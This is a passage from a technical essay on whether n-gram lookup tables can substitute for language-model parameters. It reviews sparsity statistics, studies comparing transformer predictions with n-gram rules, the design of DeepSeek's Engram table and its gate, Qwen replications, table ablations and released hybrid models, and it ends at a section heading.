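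The huge totals exaggerate the problem, because nearly all possible trigrams are nonsense that no one will write. A more useful measure is how often real held-out text contains sequences that the training text lacks. *N-gram Language Modeling Using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio, 2017) reports this for the Penn Treebank, a corpus with about a million words of training text. Of the two-word sequences in the test text, 81% had occurred in training. The share was 42% for three words, 8.6% for five and 2% for nine. A trigram table without backoff would therefore have given the correct word a probability of zero more than half the time.

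A supporter of n-gram tables can answer that corpora are now millions of times larger, which is how infini-gram finds so many long matches. But infini-gram's gains grew only with the logarithm of the memory's size, so each further gain of the same size needs about ten times as much text as the last.

### A fixed key treats paraphrases as unrelated

The natural next word is "water" after both "To make tea, first boil the" and "To make tea, first heat the". A trigram table stores the counts for "boil the" and "heat the" in separate rows. In a corpus full of recipes, "heat the" is usually followed by "oil", so the table gets the second prompt wrong even if it has counted thousands of sentences about boiling water for tea. Longer keys make this worse because each extra token is another place where the wording can differ.

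Lookup keys can be less rigid. The nearest-neighbour model looks up similar contexts, although it needs a network to work out which contexts are similar. A count table can also allow gaps, so the pattern "tea, first", then any word, then "the" covers both prompts. But each prompt fits a great many such patterns, and the model needs a way to pick the right one.

In a hybrid, the backbone can recognise the paraphrase, and the table only has to help where exact wording recurs. Some facts also offer nothing to generalise from. Reading about other villages, for example, does not reveal the surname of one village's doctor. A plain count is better for this kind of token. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that transformers did worse than counting methods at learning n-gram models with arbitrary next-symbol probabilities.

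### Distant words and calculations

The prompt "Priya left her umbrella on the tram. The next morning the driver rang to say that he had found her" should continue with "umbrella", but a trigram table predicts the next word from "found her" alone. "Nadia had 17 stamps and bought 26 more, so now she has" should continue with "43", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Even a search for the longest match is unlikely to help with this second prompt unless the corpus contains the same sum in the same words.

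The limit on short contexts has an exact form, which *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives. If a model sees only n tokens of context, its average loss cannot fall below the conditional entropy:

H_n = E[−log P(next token | n tokens of context)]

Here P is the true distribution of text and E is the average over it. More counts bring a table's loss closer to H_n but never below it. Suppose "umbrella" follows "found her" half the time and "keys" follows it the other half. A table with perfect counts gives each word a probability of 1/2, so its loss at that position stays at 0.69 nats however large the corpus grows. A model that uses the earlier sentence can bring the loss close to zero.

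This limit applies to the table alone. A hybrid's backbone processes the whole context, and a small transformer may be able to copy "umbrella" from the previous sentence. So the argument supports the second view only if larger networks are much better than small ones at using distant text or calculating, and if ordinary text requires these abilities often enough to affect the average loss.

### Networks with a short memory

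A 2017 experiment suggests that distant text contributed little to the neural networks of the time. Chelba and colleagues compared recurrent networks limited to the last few words with a count-based five-gram model and with networks that read the whole sentence so far. The results below are perplexities on the Penn Treebank and the much larger One Billion Words benchmark.

| Model | Words of context | Penn Treebank | One Billion Words |
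|---|---|---|---|
| Five-gram counts | 4 | 143 | 68 |
| Network | 4 | 106 | 70 |
| Network | 8 | 93 | 54 |
| Network | 12 | 90 | 49 |
| Network | Whole sentence so far | 95 | 48 |

With 12 words of context, the network did about as well as with the whole sentence. (Chelba and colleagues call this a 13-gram network, because they count the predicted word too.)

On the small corpus, much of the network's advantage over the five-gram model must come from making better use of the same words, mainly by generalising between similar contexts. Given the same four words of context, the network had a loss 0.30 nats lower. Eight more words of context lowered its loss by only another 0.16 nats.

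On the large corpus, however, the network given four words of context did no better than the counts, so its advantage with longer contexts came entirely from the earlier words. Enough text had apparently made up for the five-gram model's inability to generalise over four words. But counting does not extend well to longer contexts. On the Penn Treebank, a nine-gram count model had the same perplexity as the five-gram one, 143, because so few nine-word sequences recur. The network could benefit from eight or twelve words because that exact sequence did not need to appear in its training text.

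So the 2017 networks beat counts by generalising over about a dozen words, and hardly at all by remembering earlier ones. This may be due more to the limits of recurrent networks than to the nature of language. When Chelba and colleagues added a second layer, the perplexity gap between using 12 words and using the whole sentence on the large corpus widened from one point (49 against 48) to three (46 against 43), so the stronger network made more use of distant words. Transformers can use far more context than either network.

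### How much of a transformer's behaviour n-gram rules describe

Researchers can also compare a transformer's predictions with the n-gram statistics of its training text. If simple rules based on those statistics reproduced almost all of the predictions, computation beyond n-grams would have little left to explain.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares transformers' predictions with those of rules based on n-gram counts from the training text. Nguyen trained a transformer of 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and one of 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia. The rules use up to seven tokens of context, and each rule keeps each of those tokens, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard that matches anything. For "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed those exact words, and another counts what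 followed "the", any word, and "dog". For every prediction, Nguyen searched several hundred rules for the one whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's, then checked whether the rule and the transformer ranked the same token first. After "Roxy loved to", for example, both ranked "play" first, although the story continued with "climb".

| Rules allowed | Agreement on TinyStories | Agreement on Wikipedia |
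|---|---|---|
| Always the longest match | 57% | 44% |
| Best-fitting unbroken context | 65% | 53% |
| Also with tokens dropped | 71% | 59% |
| Also with wildcards | 79% | 68% |

The figures of 79% and 68% are high partly because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the network's prediction. A real table would have to choose in advance, and the one rule that does so, always using the longest match, agrees with the network far less often. Nguyen calls the rules a description and not an explanation, since they don't show why a particular rule fits a particular prompt. Agreement on the top token is also a lenient test. On Wikipedia, the network and the best rule still assigned an average of 39% of the probability differently.

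The results for different model sizes are more revealing. Nguyen trained three networks on Wikipedia and fitted the rules to each:

| Parameters | Loss | Top token correct | Top token agrees with best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.63 | 50.0% | 67.8% |
| 420 million | 2.43 | 52.3% | 67.7% |
| 1.4 billion | 2.26 | 54.9% | 67.7% |

The largest network's loss is 0.37 nats lower than the smallest's, but its agreement with n-gram rules is the same, so this measure does not detect what the larger network does better. The larger network may follow n-gram rules just as often but follow better ones. Changes during training provide some evidence for this, as predictions move from rules with short contexts towards rules with longer ones, and the best-fitting rules become more accurate. If so, a network partly learns which parts of the context to use, which a table of counts cannot supply.

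Some of the unexplained third may be noise rather than sophisticated computation. Nguyen trained five networks on the same stories in different orders, and the rules fitted best where the networks agreed. Nguyen suggests that the predictions may be mostly noise where the networks disagreed.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, covered a wider range of sizes. The range comes from Pythia, a family of open networks with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with copies saved at many points in training. They tried to predict the log probability that each network gives to a word from the word's overall frequency, its five-gram probability in the training text, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it.

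Early in training, the three together explain between 86% and 98% of the variation from word to word, depending on the model. The share then falls, but it levels off in networks with fewer than about half a billion parameters. It falls most in the largest networks, where it still stays above 50%. Word frequency accounts for much of the early peak, so these percentages do not measure what n-grams alone explain.

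Part of this result favours the first view. As networks grow, their predictions depend less on word frequency alone and more on five-gram probability, so larger networks seem to learn longer word sequences. (*The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) also finds that the match with word frequency weakens as models grow.) But the three quantities lose the most explanatory power in the largest networks late in training, when those networks already outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues infer that the largest networks probably use more complex cues as well.

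*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope et al., 2024) tested Pythia on random text with the right word frequencies or the right bigram frequencies but no other structure. Measuring each network's loss on this text throughout training shows when the network relies on simple statistics, though not how much of its behaviour they explain. The loss reached a low point within the first few hundred steps, rose until about step 1,000 as the networks picked up more complex patterns, and then fell again. The second fall seems to come from a new ability, since the 12-billion-parameter network now did better the further it read. It was apparently working out the statistics from the random text itself, which a table fixed in advance cannot do.

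In the smaller networks, the loss on gibberish tended to rise again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that all networks learn the simple statistics early but only the larger ones have room to keep them. If they are right, a table could restore what a small network had lost. Their explanation is compatible with the finding that larger networks depend less on word frequency, because a network can retain a statistic and still ignore it when the rest of the sentence is more informative.

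### Why high agreement does not settle the matter

N-gram statistics describe real patterns in the text, so any good predictor's outputs will often match them, even if it computes each prediction without recalling stored n-grams. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) calls the correlation between a model's outputs and its training data "distributional memorization", but a high correlation is weak evidence about how the model makes its predictions.

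Models can also differ greatly despite high agreement with n-gram rules. Suppose that n-gram rules describe 80% of tokens, and that a small and a large network both have a loss of 1 nat on these. On the other 20%, suppose the small network's loss is 6 nats and the large one's is 4.

| | Rule-like tokens (80%) | Other tokens (20%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Large network | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |

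The whole gap of 0.4 nats comes from tokens that the rules do not describe, so a table that reproduced the rules perfectly would not reduce it. The real figures could also support the opposite conclusion, if the larger model's extra successes were mostly rare names that a table could store. Checking this requires looking at the individual tokens that the larger model predicts better.

### Where the larger model gains

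*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares two models from the DeepSeek R1 family, which write out their reasoning before they answer. One has 1.5 billion parameters and the other has 32 billion. The researchers checked whether the smaller model would have chosen the same token as the larger one at each of 7.6 million positions in text the larger one had written. Where the choices differed, the larger model finished the sentence once from each token, and a third model judged whether the meaning or logic had changed.

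| Type of question | Different token | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Programming | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

The two models agreed on 89% of tokens, but the larger one was 4.8 times as accurate on AIME, a mathematics competition. The smaller model would have taken the reasoning in a different direction at 2.8% of tokens, or about 28 times in a thousand-token solution, and a single error at one of these points can make the answer wrong. Fu and colleagues built a system that switches to the larger model at such points. The larger model supplied 12.9% of the tokens, and the system was 4.6 times as accurate as the small model alone.

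So a small share of tokens can account for most of the difference in ability. It is less clear what kind of tokens these are. Rare tokens were more likely to change the meaning, and the two models differed most on question answering, which both fit the first view. One example fits the second view. When asked for a calculation that involves squaring a number made up of nines, the larger model writes that the square is hard and rewrites the problem, while the smaller one starts writing digits immediately. Word counts would be a poor guide to which approach is better. The small model had been trained to imitate a stronger model's answers, so two models trained separately would probably agree less often.

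Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual held-out tokens across 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters. For a typical token, the loss stays high up to a certain model size, drops over a fairly narrow range of sizes and then stays low. The smooth scaling curve is the sum of many such drops at different sizes. A larger model therefore improves mostly on a limited set of tokens that the smaller one cannot predict.

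Wang and colleagues tracked the order in which networks learn tokens during training. The networks learned common tokens before rare ones, and general prose before reasoning and code. The study also measured how much context each token needs, defined as the shortest context that gives 90% of the performance with full context. The networks learned tokens that need only a few words of context early, and those that need more than 256 tokens last. If models also learn tokens in this order as they grow in size, which measurements made during training cannot establish alone, then larger models improve both on the rare tokens central to the first view and on the tokens central to the second, which depend on distant context or reasoning.

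Research on human reading compares model sizes more directly. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) found that models of all sizes predict frequent words well and that larger ones do better on rare words. The larger models kept some of this advantage even when every model was given only nine tokens of context. The paper attributes the advantage partly to a longer effective context and partly to stronger associations between nearby words. According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), earlier work found that the larger the model, the more it underestimates how long people take to read names, presumably because it predicts the names better than readers do.

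The nine-token result counts against the part of the second view about distant words, because some of the benefit of size evidently needs no distant text. But an n-gram table might not provide the same benefit. The larger model's stronger local associations may be memorised phrases, or they may be better guesses about phrases it has never seen. The most direct test of the two views would be to check whether an n-gram table has the right token at the positions where the larger model did better, and none of these comparisons included that test.

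### What this view predicts

If the second view is right, a table should help a small network most, because a small network has not absorbed many of the word sequences in its training text. A large network has absorbed most of the useful ones, and its remaining loss comes largely from tokens that no count can predict. The gain from infini-gram did shrink with size, from 0.27 nats for the smallest GPT-Neo to 0.11 for GPT-J. But a gain in nats can shrink while the multiplier holds steady, so the multiplier is a better test. In the earlier example, a gain of 0.1 nats gave the 100-million-parameter network a multiplier of 1.47. A billion-parameter network would need a gain of only 0.045 nats for the same multiplier. The second view predicts that it would gain less than that, and that the multiplier would fall towards 1 as networks grow.

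This view also predicts that tables will do little for reasoning. An incidental result in *Beyond Text Compression* (2025), a study of how to split text into tokens, fits this prediction. Models with 2.7 billion parameters beat models with 350 million on multiple-choice reasoning tasks, by a wider margin than on knowledge tasks. A table may supply the second half of a rare surname, but it can't help with Nadia's sum. A hybrid with the same loss as a larger plain model should therefore do better on names and set phrases, and worse on arithmetic, code and any question that takes several steps.

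## The view that lookup and computation do different jobs

The second view predicts that a table of phrases will do little for reasoning. The third view predicts that the table will help with reasoning too, even though it contains no reasoning. On this view, a plain network spends part of its computation recognising names and set phrases. A table can do that with a few lookups, which leaves the network more capacity for everything else.

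Cheng, Zeng and colleagues made this argument in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* in January 2026 and tested it with Engram, an n-gram embedding table. Most of them work at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They renamed the module Deep Sparse Embedding when they presented the work at the ACL conference in July, but DeepSeek still uses the name Engram for the tables in its own models.

### Recognising a phrase takes several layers

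A transformer is a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, its hidden state, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer updates the hidden state twice. Attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes the result separately at each position. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the hidden state after the last layer.

Cheng and colleagues borrow an example from earlier research that translated hidden states into words. For the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the translations were roughly as follows:

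| Layer | What the hidden state of "Wales" describes |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles |

The network needs six layers to work out something that is the same every time. Cheng and colleagues call this "an expensive runtime reconstruction of a static lookup table". If a table supplied a vector for the whole phrase at layer 2, the next few layers could do something else.

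The example does not show how much capacity a network uses this way, though. A hidden state in their models has 2,560 entries, so the same six layers can process plenty of other information about the sentence while they identify Diana.

### Looking up "New York City"

Suppose the model has just read "New York City" and each word is one token. At "City", Engram works as follows:

1. Merge equivalent tokens. The vocabulary has separate entries for "City", "city" and the same words with a space in front. A fixed list gives them all one number, which shrinks a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens by 23%.
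2. Form the bigram and the trigram that end at the current token, "york city" and "new york city".
3. Hash each of them in eight different ways. This gives sixteen row numbers, each for a different table.
4. Fetch the sixteen rows and join them end to end into one vector, e. In the main model it has 1,280 entries.
5. Multiply e by two learned matrices to get a key, k, and a value, v. Compare the key with the hidden state to get a gate, α, between 0 and 1, and multiply the value by it.
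6. Apply a short convolution, which adds a learned combination of the gated values at this position and at those three, six and nine tokens back.
7. Add the result to the hidden state, and carry on with the layer's attention and feed-forward steps.

The rows are learned vectors, whereas the table in *The COUNT* stores counts. The vector for "New York City" can encode any information useful to later layers, such as that the phrase names a place in America, and need not favour any particular next word.

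A bigger table adds no work per token, because the module always reads sixteen rows. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can start fetching rows before the network needs them. When Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory, outside the graphics processor, text processing slowed by less than 3% in networks of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

### Shared rows and the gate

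After merging, the vocabulary has about 99,000 tokens, which allows about 10^15 trigrams. The tables have only millions of rows, so unrelated phrases have to share them, causing hash collisions.

Here is a toy version with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and the simple remainder hash from earlier. If "new" is number 12, "york" 45 and "city" 78, the trigram written as a single number is 124578. (Engram's hash multiplies and mixes the token numbers differently, but for the same purpose.)

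| Trigram | As one number | Row in a table of 101 | Row in a table of 103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| new york city | 124578 | 45 | 51 |
| red brick wall | 301833 | 45 | 43 |

The two phrases collide in the first table but not in the second. With eight tables, two phrases are very unlikely to collide in all of them, so nearly every phrase has its own combination of rows even if it has no row to itself. But each shared row is a compromise between the phrases that use it, so the joined vector contains some noise.

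The table also cannot resolve ambiguity. A match report about York City, an English football club, might mention "the new York City manager". Because step 1 ignores capitals, this phrase produces the same trigram as the American city's name and fetches the same rows. The hidden state, however, may already contain information about football from earlier in the text.

This is why the module needs a gate. With h for the hidden state and d for its number of entries, the gate is:

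α = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

Here norm rescales a vector to a standard size, the dot measures how well the two vectors agree, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the score is 2, the gate is 0.88 and most of the retrieved vector gets through. If the score is −2, the gate is 0.12. The network learns the matrix that produces k, and so learns what counts as agreement. (The networks in these experiments actually keep four parallel versions of the hidden state, and each has its own gate.)

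The per-word weight that Bakhtin and colleagues used in 2018 had a similar purpose, but it was used only to choose between two finished predictions. Engram's gate acts near the start of the network, so later layers can still modify or discard what it lets through.

Cheng and colleagues published pictures of gates opening at the end of "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way". Each token has eight gates, and the pictures show only the ones that responded most clearly to phrases. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured gates more systematically in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a large model with Engram tables. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three pieces of "Pianoplayers". The gates also depended on context. For the phrase "a good", the sum of the squared gates was 57 times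 as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

Chen and colleagues also recorded the gates on 4,000 trivia questions about mostly obscure subjects. Rows that had come up more than a thousand times in a sample of ordinary text served about a third of the bigram lookups in an early layer, but accounted for less than 4% of the table's influence, as estimated from the gate and the size of the stored vector. Gates were also smaller for frequent phrases in the general English, Chinese and code they tested, though in some cases only slightly. So the table seems to contribute most on rare names, as the first view would predict, and little on common phrases, which a network must recognise far more often.

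### Dividing parameters between experts and a table

DeepSeek's networks are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only some of the sub-networks, or experts. The experts and table rows that a token does not use take up memory but require no computation. Cheng and colleagues wanted to know how best to divide these idle parameters between experts and a table.

They trained two series of models, one with 5.7 billion total parameters per model and the other with 9.9 billion. About a tenth of the parameters were active on each token. Models in the same series had the same number of total and active parameters and differed only in how the inactive ones were divided.

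As the table's share grows from zero, the loss first falls and then rises. The best models had 20–25% of their idle parameters in the table. In the larger series, this put about two billion parameters in the table and lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. That improvement of 0.014 nats means the correct token gets about 1.4% more probability on average.

If the two components do different jobs, we would expect a U-shaped curve. The first table parameters help more than the experts they replace. At the bottom of the U, a parameter helps equally in either place, and beyond that point, losing another expert hurts more than the larger table helps. If tables and experts stored the same things with different efficiency, the best split would more likely be all tables or all experts. But diminishing returns within each component could also produce a U, so the curve alone doesn't show what the jobs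 are.

The experts-only model and the hybrid performed about equally when the table had 60% of the idle parameters. In the larger series, a backbone of roughly 4.6 billion parameters with a table of 5.3 billion thus matched a plain model of 9.9 billion, about 2.2 times the backbone's size. But the backbone, though it stored fewer parameters, used as many on each token as the plain model did, so the table replaced idle experts without reducing computation.

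*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, confirms the shape of the curve. With the total number of parameters fixed, the loss was 1.202 without a table, 1.200 with 10% of the parameters in one, 1.197 with 25% and 1.201 with 50%. The improvement was even smaller than DeepSeek's, but the best split was about the same.

### Scores at equal size and computation

Cheng and colleagues then trained two larger models on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. Each had 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active on each token. The plain model had 72 routed experts. Engram-27B had 55, which freed 5.7 billion parameters for its lookup table.

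| Type of task | Test | Plain | With table | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| | CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | 57.9 | 61.9 | +4.0 |
| | TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| | PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| Reasoning | BBH (difficult puzzles) | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |
| | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 |
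| | WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.6 | 67.8 | +0.2 |
| Reading | DROP (questions about a passage) | 55.7 | 59.0 | +3.3 |
| | RACE-High (school reading tests) | 75.4 | 78.2 | +2.8 |
| Programming | HumanEval | 37.8 | 40.8 | +3.0 |
| | MBPP | 46.6 | 48.2 | +1.6 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K (school word problems) | 58.4 | 60.6 | +2.2 |
| | MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |

The gains on reasoning, programming and mathematics are about as large as those on knowledge, and the BBH score rises more than the MMLU score. This is hard to explain if the table only adds facts. The PopQA result is even harder to reconcile with the first view. If a table's main advantage were that it stores rare facts more efficiently than a network does, the PopQA score should have improved most, but it hardly changed. A version with a much bigger table, of 18.5 billion parameters, scored 21.2.

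The scores improved far more than the loss would suggest. Loss on held-out text fell by only 0.012 nats, from 1.634 to 1.622. A dense network (one without experts) of 4.1 billion parameters in the same paper had a loss of 1.768 and scored 42.8 on BBH. The plain 27B model's loss was 0.134 nats lower than that network's, and its score was 8.1 points higher. At the same rate, a drop of 0.012 nats would add less than one point, yet the table added five. Perhaps the table helps with reasoning in a way that average loss barely reflects, as in the third view. But each design had just one training run, and scores like these can move by a point or more by luck. The model with the bigger table had a still lower loss but scored 38.4 on HumanEval, 2.4 points below Engram-27B. Cheng and colleagues attribute such setbacks to too little training.

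The Qwen team ran two sets of experiments that provide a useful check. In one, they added the table to a fixed network, and in the other, they removed experts to make room for it, as Cheng and colleagues had done. The two sets used different models, so only neighbouring columns are comparable.

| Test | No table | Table added | No table | Table replaces experts (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.585 | 1.541 | 1.202 | 1.197 |
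| MMLU | 62.8 | 64.7 | 68.3 | 67.7 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 66.9 | 72.1 | 70.8 | 70.7 |
| BBH | 53.4 | 57.6 | 65.7 | 65.5 |
| GSM8K | 59.2 | 64.0 | 74.8 | 73.7 |
| MATH | 32.5 | 37.3 | 46.0 | 46.6 |

Adding the table improved everything, including mathematics, which counts against the second view's prediction that tables do little for reasoning. But when the table replaced experts, it lowered the loss and barely changed the scores. BBH fell by 0.2 points, whereas Cheng and colleagues had found a gain of five.

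The claim that a table improves reasoning more than the same number of parameters in experts rests mainly on DeepSeek's runs, and the one close replication did not reproduce it. The amount of training may explain the difference. The Qwen team trained on 300 tokens per active parameter, against about 69 for Engram-27B. If a table mainly helps a network learn sooner, its advantage would shrink in a longer run. This explanation is a guess that neither group tested.

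None of these comparisons is between a small network and a large one. Engram-27B has a 21-billion-parameter backbone and a table about a quarter of that size, and the model it is compared with has the same total number of parameters and does the same amount of computation. A direct test would compare the dense 4.1-billion-parameter network, with a table added, to the plain 27B model. Cheng and colleagues added a table to a dense network of about that size, but only to measure speed. Their results are evidence about how to allocate a given number of parameters. A network could benefit from dividing work between lookup and computation even if no table made a small network match a large one.

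### Long texts

The third view makes a similar prediction about attention. If a table handles short phrases, attention should have more capacity for distant text.

To test this, Cheng and colleagues trained both 27B models further on long documents, up to 32,768 tokens, and gave them retrieval tests, in which the answer is somewhere in a long text the model has just read. To check that Engram didn't do better only because it was a better model overall, they also tested an earlier copy of it, saved when its loss matched the finished plain model's.

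| Test | Plain | Engram, equal loss | Engram, equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one planted fact | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.3 |
| Find several planted facts at once | 84.2 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Follow a chain of variables | 77.0 | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| List the most frequent words | 73.0 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| Answer questions | 34.5 | 37.5 | 40.5 |

This is the best evidence for the third view. A lookup based on the last three tokens can't reach a fact planted thousands of tokens earlier, so the improvement has to come from how the network uses its context. The improvement also appears when the two models have equal loss, which suggests that they differ in kind and not only in quality.

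The tests are noisy, though. An even earlier copy of Engram, with a higher loss than either of the others, scored 44.0 on question answering, better than the finished model. Noise of that size could explain the gain in the last row, but probably not the gains of ten points or more.

### What changes in the early layers

Cheng and colleagues also looked inside the networks for signs that the table saves work. In the first test, they took the hidden state at each layer and applied the step that normally turns the final hidden state into next-token probabilities. They then measured how far these early predictions were from the model's final ones. With Engram, the early predictions were closer to the final ones, especially in the first few layers.

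The second test compared layers between the two models. In each layer, Cheng and colleagues measured which named entities, such as people and places, had similar hidden states. Two layers match well if the same entities are similar to each other in both. The best match for layer 5 of Engram-27B was around layer 12 of the plain model. They conclude that a table has much the same effect as making the network deeper.

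A phrase table should help most with names, however, so the seven-layer difference does not apply to text in general. Neither test establishes that the network uses the freed layers for further processing. It could identify New York City at layer 5 instead of layer 12 and do no additional work in the remaining layers.

Moving the table tests this more directly. If the table helps by relieving the early layers of work, it should help little near the end of the network, where that work is already done. In a 12-layer model, Cheng and colleagues measured a loss of 1.808 without a table and 1.770 with one at layer 2, and the benefit shrank as they moved the table deeper, as this explanation predicts. Layer 1 was also worse than layer 2, presumably because the gate relies on context in the hidden state, which requires at least one round of attention.

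The Qwen team got a different result. Each row below is a separate model, and the average covers nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

| Position of the table | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 45.4 |
| Layer 2 | 1.541 | 47.9 |
| Layer 10 | 1.544 | 46.6 |
| Layer 15 | 1.543 | 47.4 |
| Layer 25 | 1.541 | 47.4 |

A table at layer 25, which the team considers deep, lowered the loss by exactly as much as one at layer 2. The table at layer 25 can't have reduced the work of the 24 layers before it, so at least in these models, most of the gain must come from what the table adds rather than from freeing early layers for other work.

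### Switching the table off

Another way to find out what a table does is to silence it in a finished model and repeat the tests. Cheng and colleagues did this without retraining the network. In *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B*, a blog post about a newer model, Kellogg (2026) grouped their results by type of task:

| Type of task | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 7–19% |
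| Common-sense reasoning | 15–19% |
| Reasoning that needs knowledge | 22–28% |
| Programming | 24–42% |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 33–64% |
| Factual recall | 56–71% |

The two ends of the list fit the third view well. Without the table, the model loses most of its facts but can still answer questions about a passage it is given. *Let the Gate Decide* reports the same pattern for factual recall in a released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which fell from 52.4 to about 15.6 on PopQA when its tables returned nothing. The model still gave well-formed answers with incorrect facts.

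The results for mathematics fit this view less well. Removing the table cut the score on the competition problems in MATH by 64%, nearly as much as for factual recall, although the network should do the calculation if the two jobs are cleanly divided. Kellogg suggests that solving a problem also takes stored know-how, such as when to use the formula for a slope, and that some of this may be in the table. The loss could also be a side effect of the removal, because the network had never run without its table and an odd hidden state at one step can spoil a long solution. Cheng and colleagues give this as their reason for relying only on the results for facts and reading.

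Clear results from the test are also easy to over-interpret, because they show only where this model stores its facts, not that the facts have to be stored there. The plain 27B model, which has no table, scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, 1.9 points below Engram-27B. Training stores facts in the table when a model has one, but it stores nearly as many in the experts when there is no table.

### Tables in released models

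Several Chinese companies now put n-gram embedding tables in models that anyone can download. The table below lists sizes in billions of parameters and includes Engram-27B for comparison.

| Model | Main network | N-gram table | Table's share | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram-27B | 21 | 5.7 | 21% | 3.8 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | about 38 | over 30 | about 44% | about 3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 | 51 | 29% | 6 |
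| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 | 196 | 26% | up to 16 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 | 20.5 | 37% | about 3 |

LongCat-Flash-Lite, from the delivery company Meituan, gives by far the largest share of its parameters to N-gram memory, about twice the share that worked best in DeepSeek's experiment. It still beat a mixture-of-experts model with the same total number of parameters, and did especially well at programming and at tasks that require tools.

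In two of the makers' reports, a small model with a table appears to match a much larger one. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which came out of the Qwen team's experiments, beats the team's previous flagship, a 397-billion-parameter model, on eight of fourteen tests and is at most 2.6 points behind on the others. It has about a third as many active parameters and trained on a third as much text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on the model of that name, says that before fine-tuning the model is on a par with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has three times as many total parameters and four times as many active ones.

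But these new models differ from the old ones in much more than the table. Both have redesigned attention, and DeepSeek partly credits better training data. The Qwen team's experiments suggest how much the table adds by itself. Adding one raised the average over nine tests by 2.5 points, from 45.4 to 47.9. Making it four times as large lowered the loss further, from 1.541 to 1.526, but only the scores on Chinese exam questions kept improving.

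The newest of these models, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out in December 2026. Qwen lists it at 57 billion parameters, which includes the table and a small module that drafts several tokens ahead. According to Kellogg, it looks up the bigram and the trigram at each token in eight ways each, as Engram does, and joins the resulting sixteen rows of 128 numbers. The table takes up about 41 gigabytes and can stay in main memory or on disk, so the graphics processor has to hold only the 35-billion-parameter network. Kellogg regards this as the way to build Karpathy's cognitive core. But the network is 35 times the size that Karpathy had in mind, and the losses in mathematics suggest that switching off a table removes more than obscure knowledge.

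### Keys made from hidden states

All of these tables use the words themselves as keys, so "boil the" and "heat the" still lead to different rows. In *Lngram*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) use learned keys instead. Their module converts each hidden state into one of a set of learned symbols and looks up short sequences of these symbols. Two phrasings that the network represents in the same way can then share a row. The method also works for images, which have no words to look up. In their tests, it did better than both plain transformers and Engram.

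*Lngram v2* (Zheng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version, built into a large model for text and images. The module turns hidden states into binary codes and uses them directly as row addresses, so it needs no hash. In experiments on words with several meanings, the retrieved vectors made the model favour answers that suited the context.

This partly addresses the second view's objection to rigid keys, but it makes the table harder to keep in slow memory. An ordinary n-gram table can be stored there because its row numbers depend only on the text. With Lngram, a computer can't determine which rows to fetch until the network has computed the hidden state. As the keys depend more on the network, the memory becomes less like a table of n-grams, and the network's layers have to do more of the phrase recognition that the table was supposed to take over.

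## How many network parameters a table replaces

DeepSeek and the Qwen team each compared tables with experts at one or two network sizes. Kocur, an independent researcher in Warsaw, measured how many ordinary network parameters a table replaces. The November 2026 study uses backbones of 16, 47, 107, 204 and 349 million parameters and one larger plain model of 550 million.

All of these networks were trained on Polish texts printed before 1918. The corpus has 6.7 billion tokens, and a full training run uses 1.34 billion of them. Kocur removed near-identical documents and held out some of the rest, then moved a held-out document back into the training text if at least half of its five-word sequences also appeared there.

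### The Chorus module

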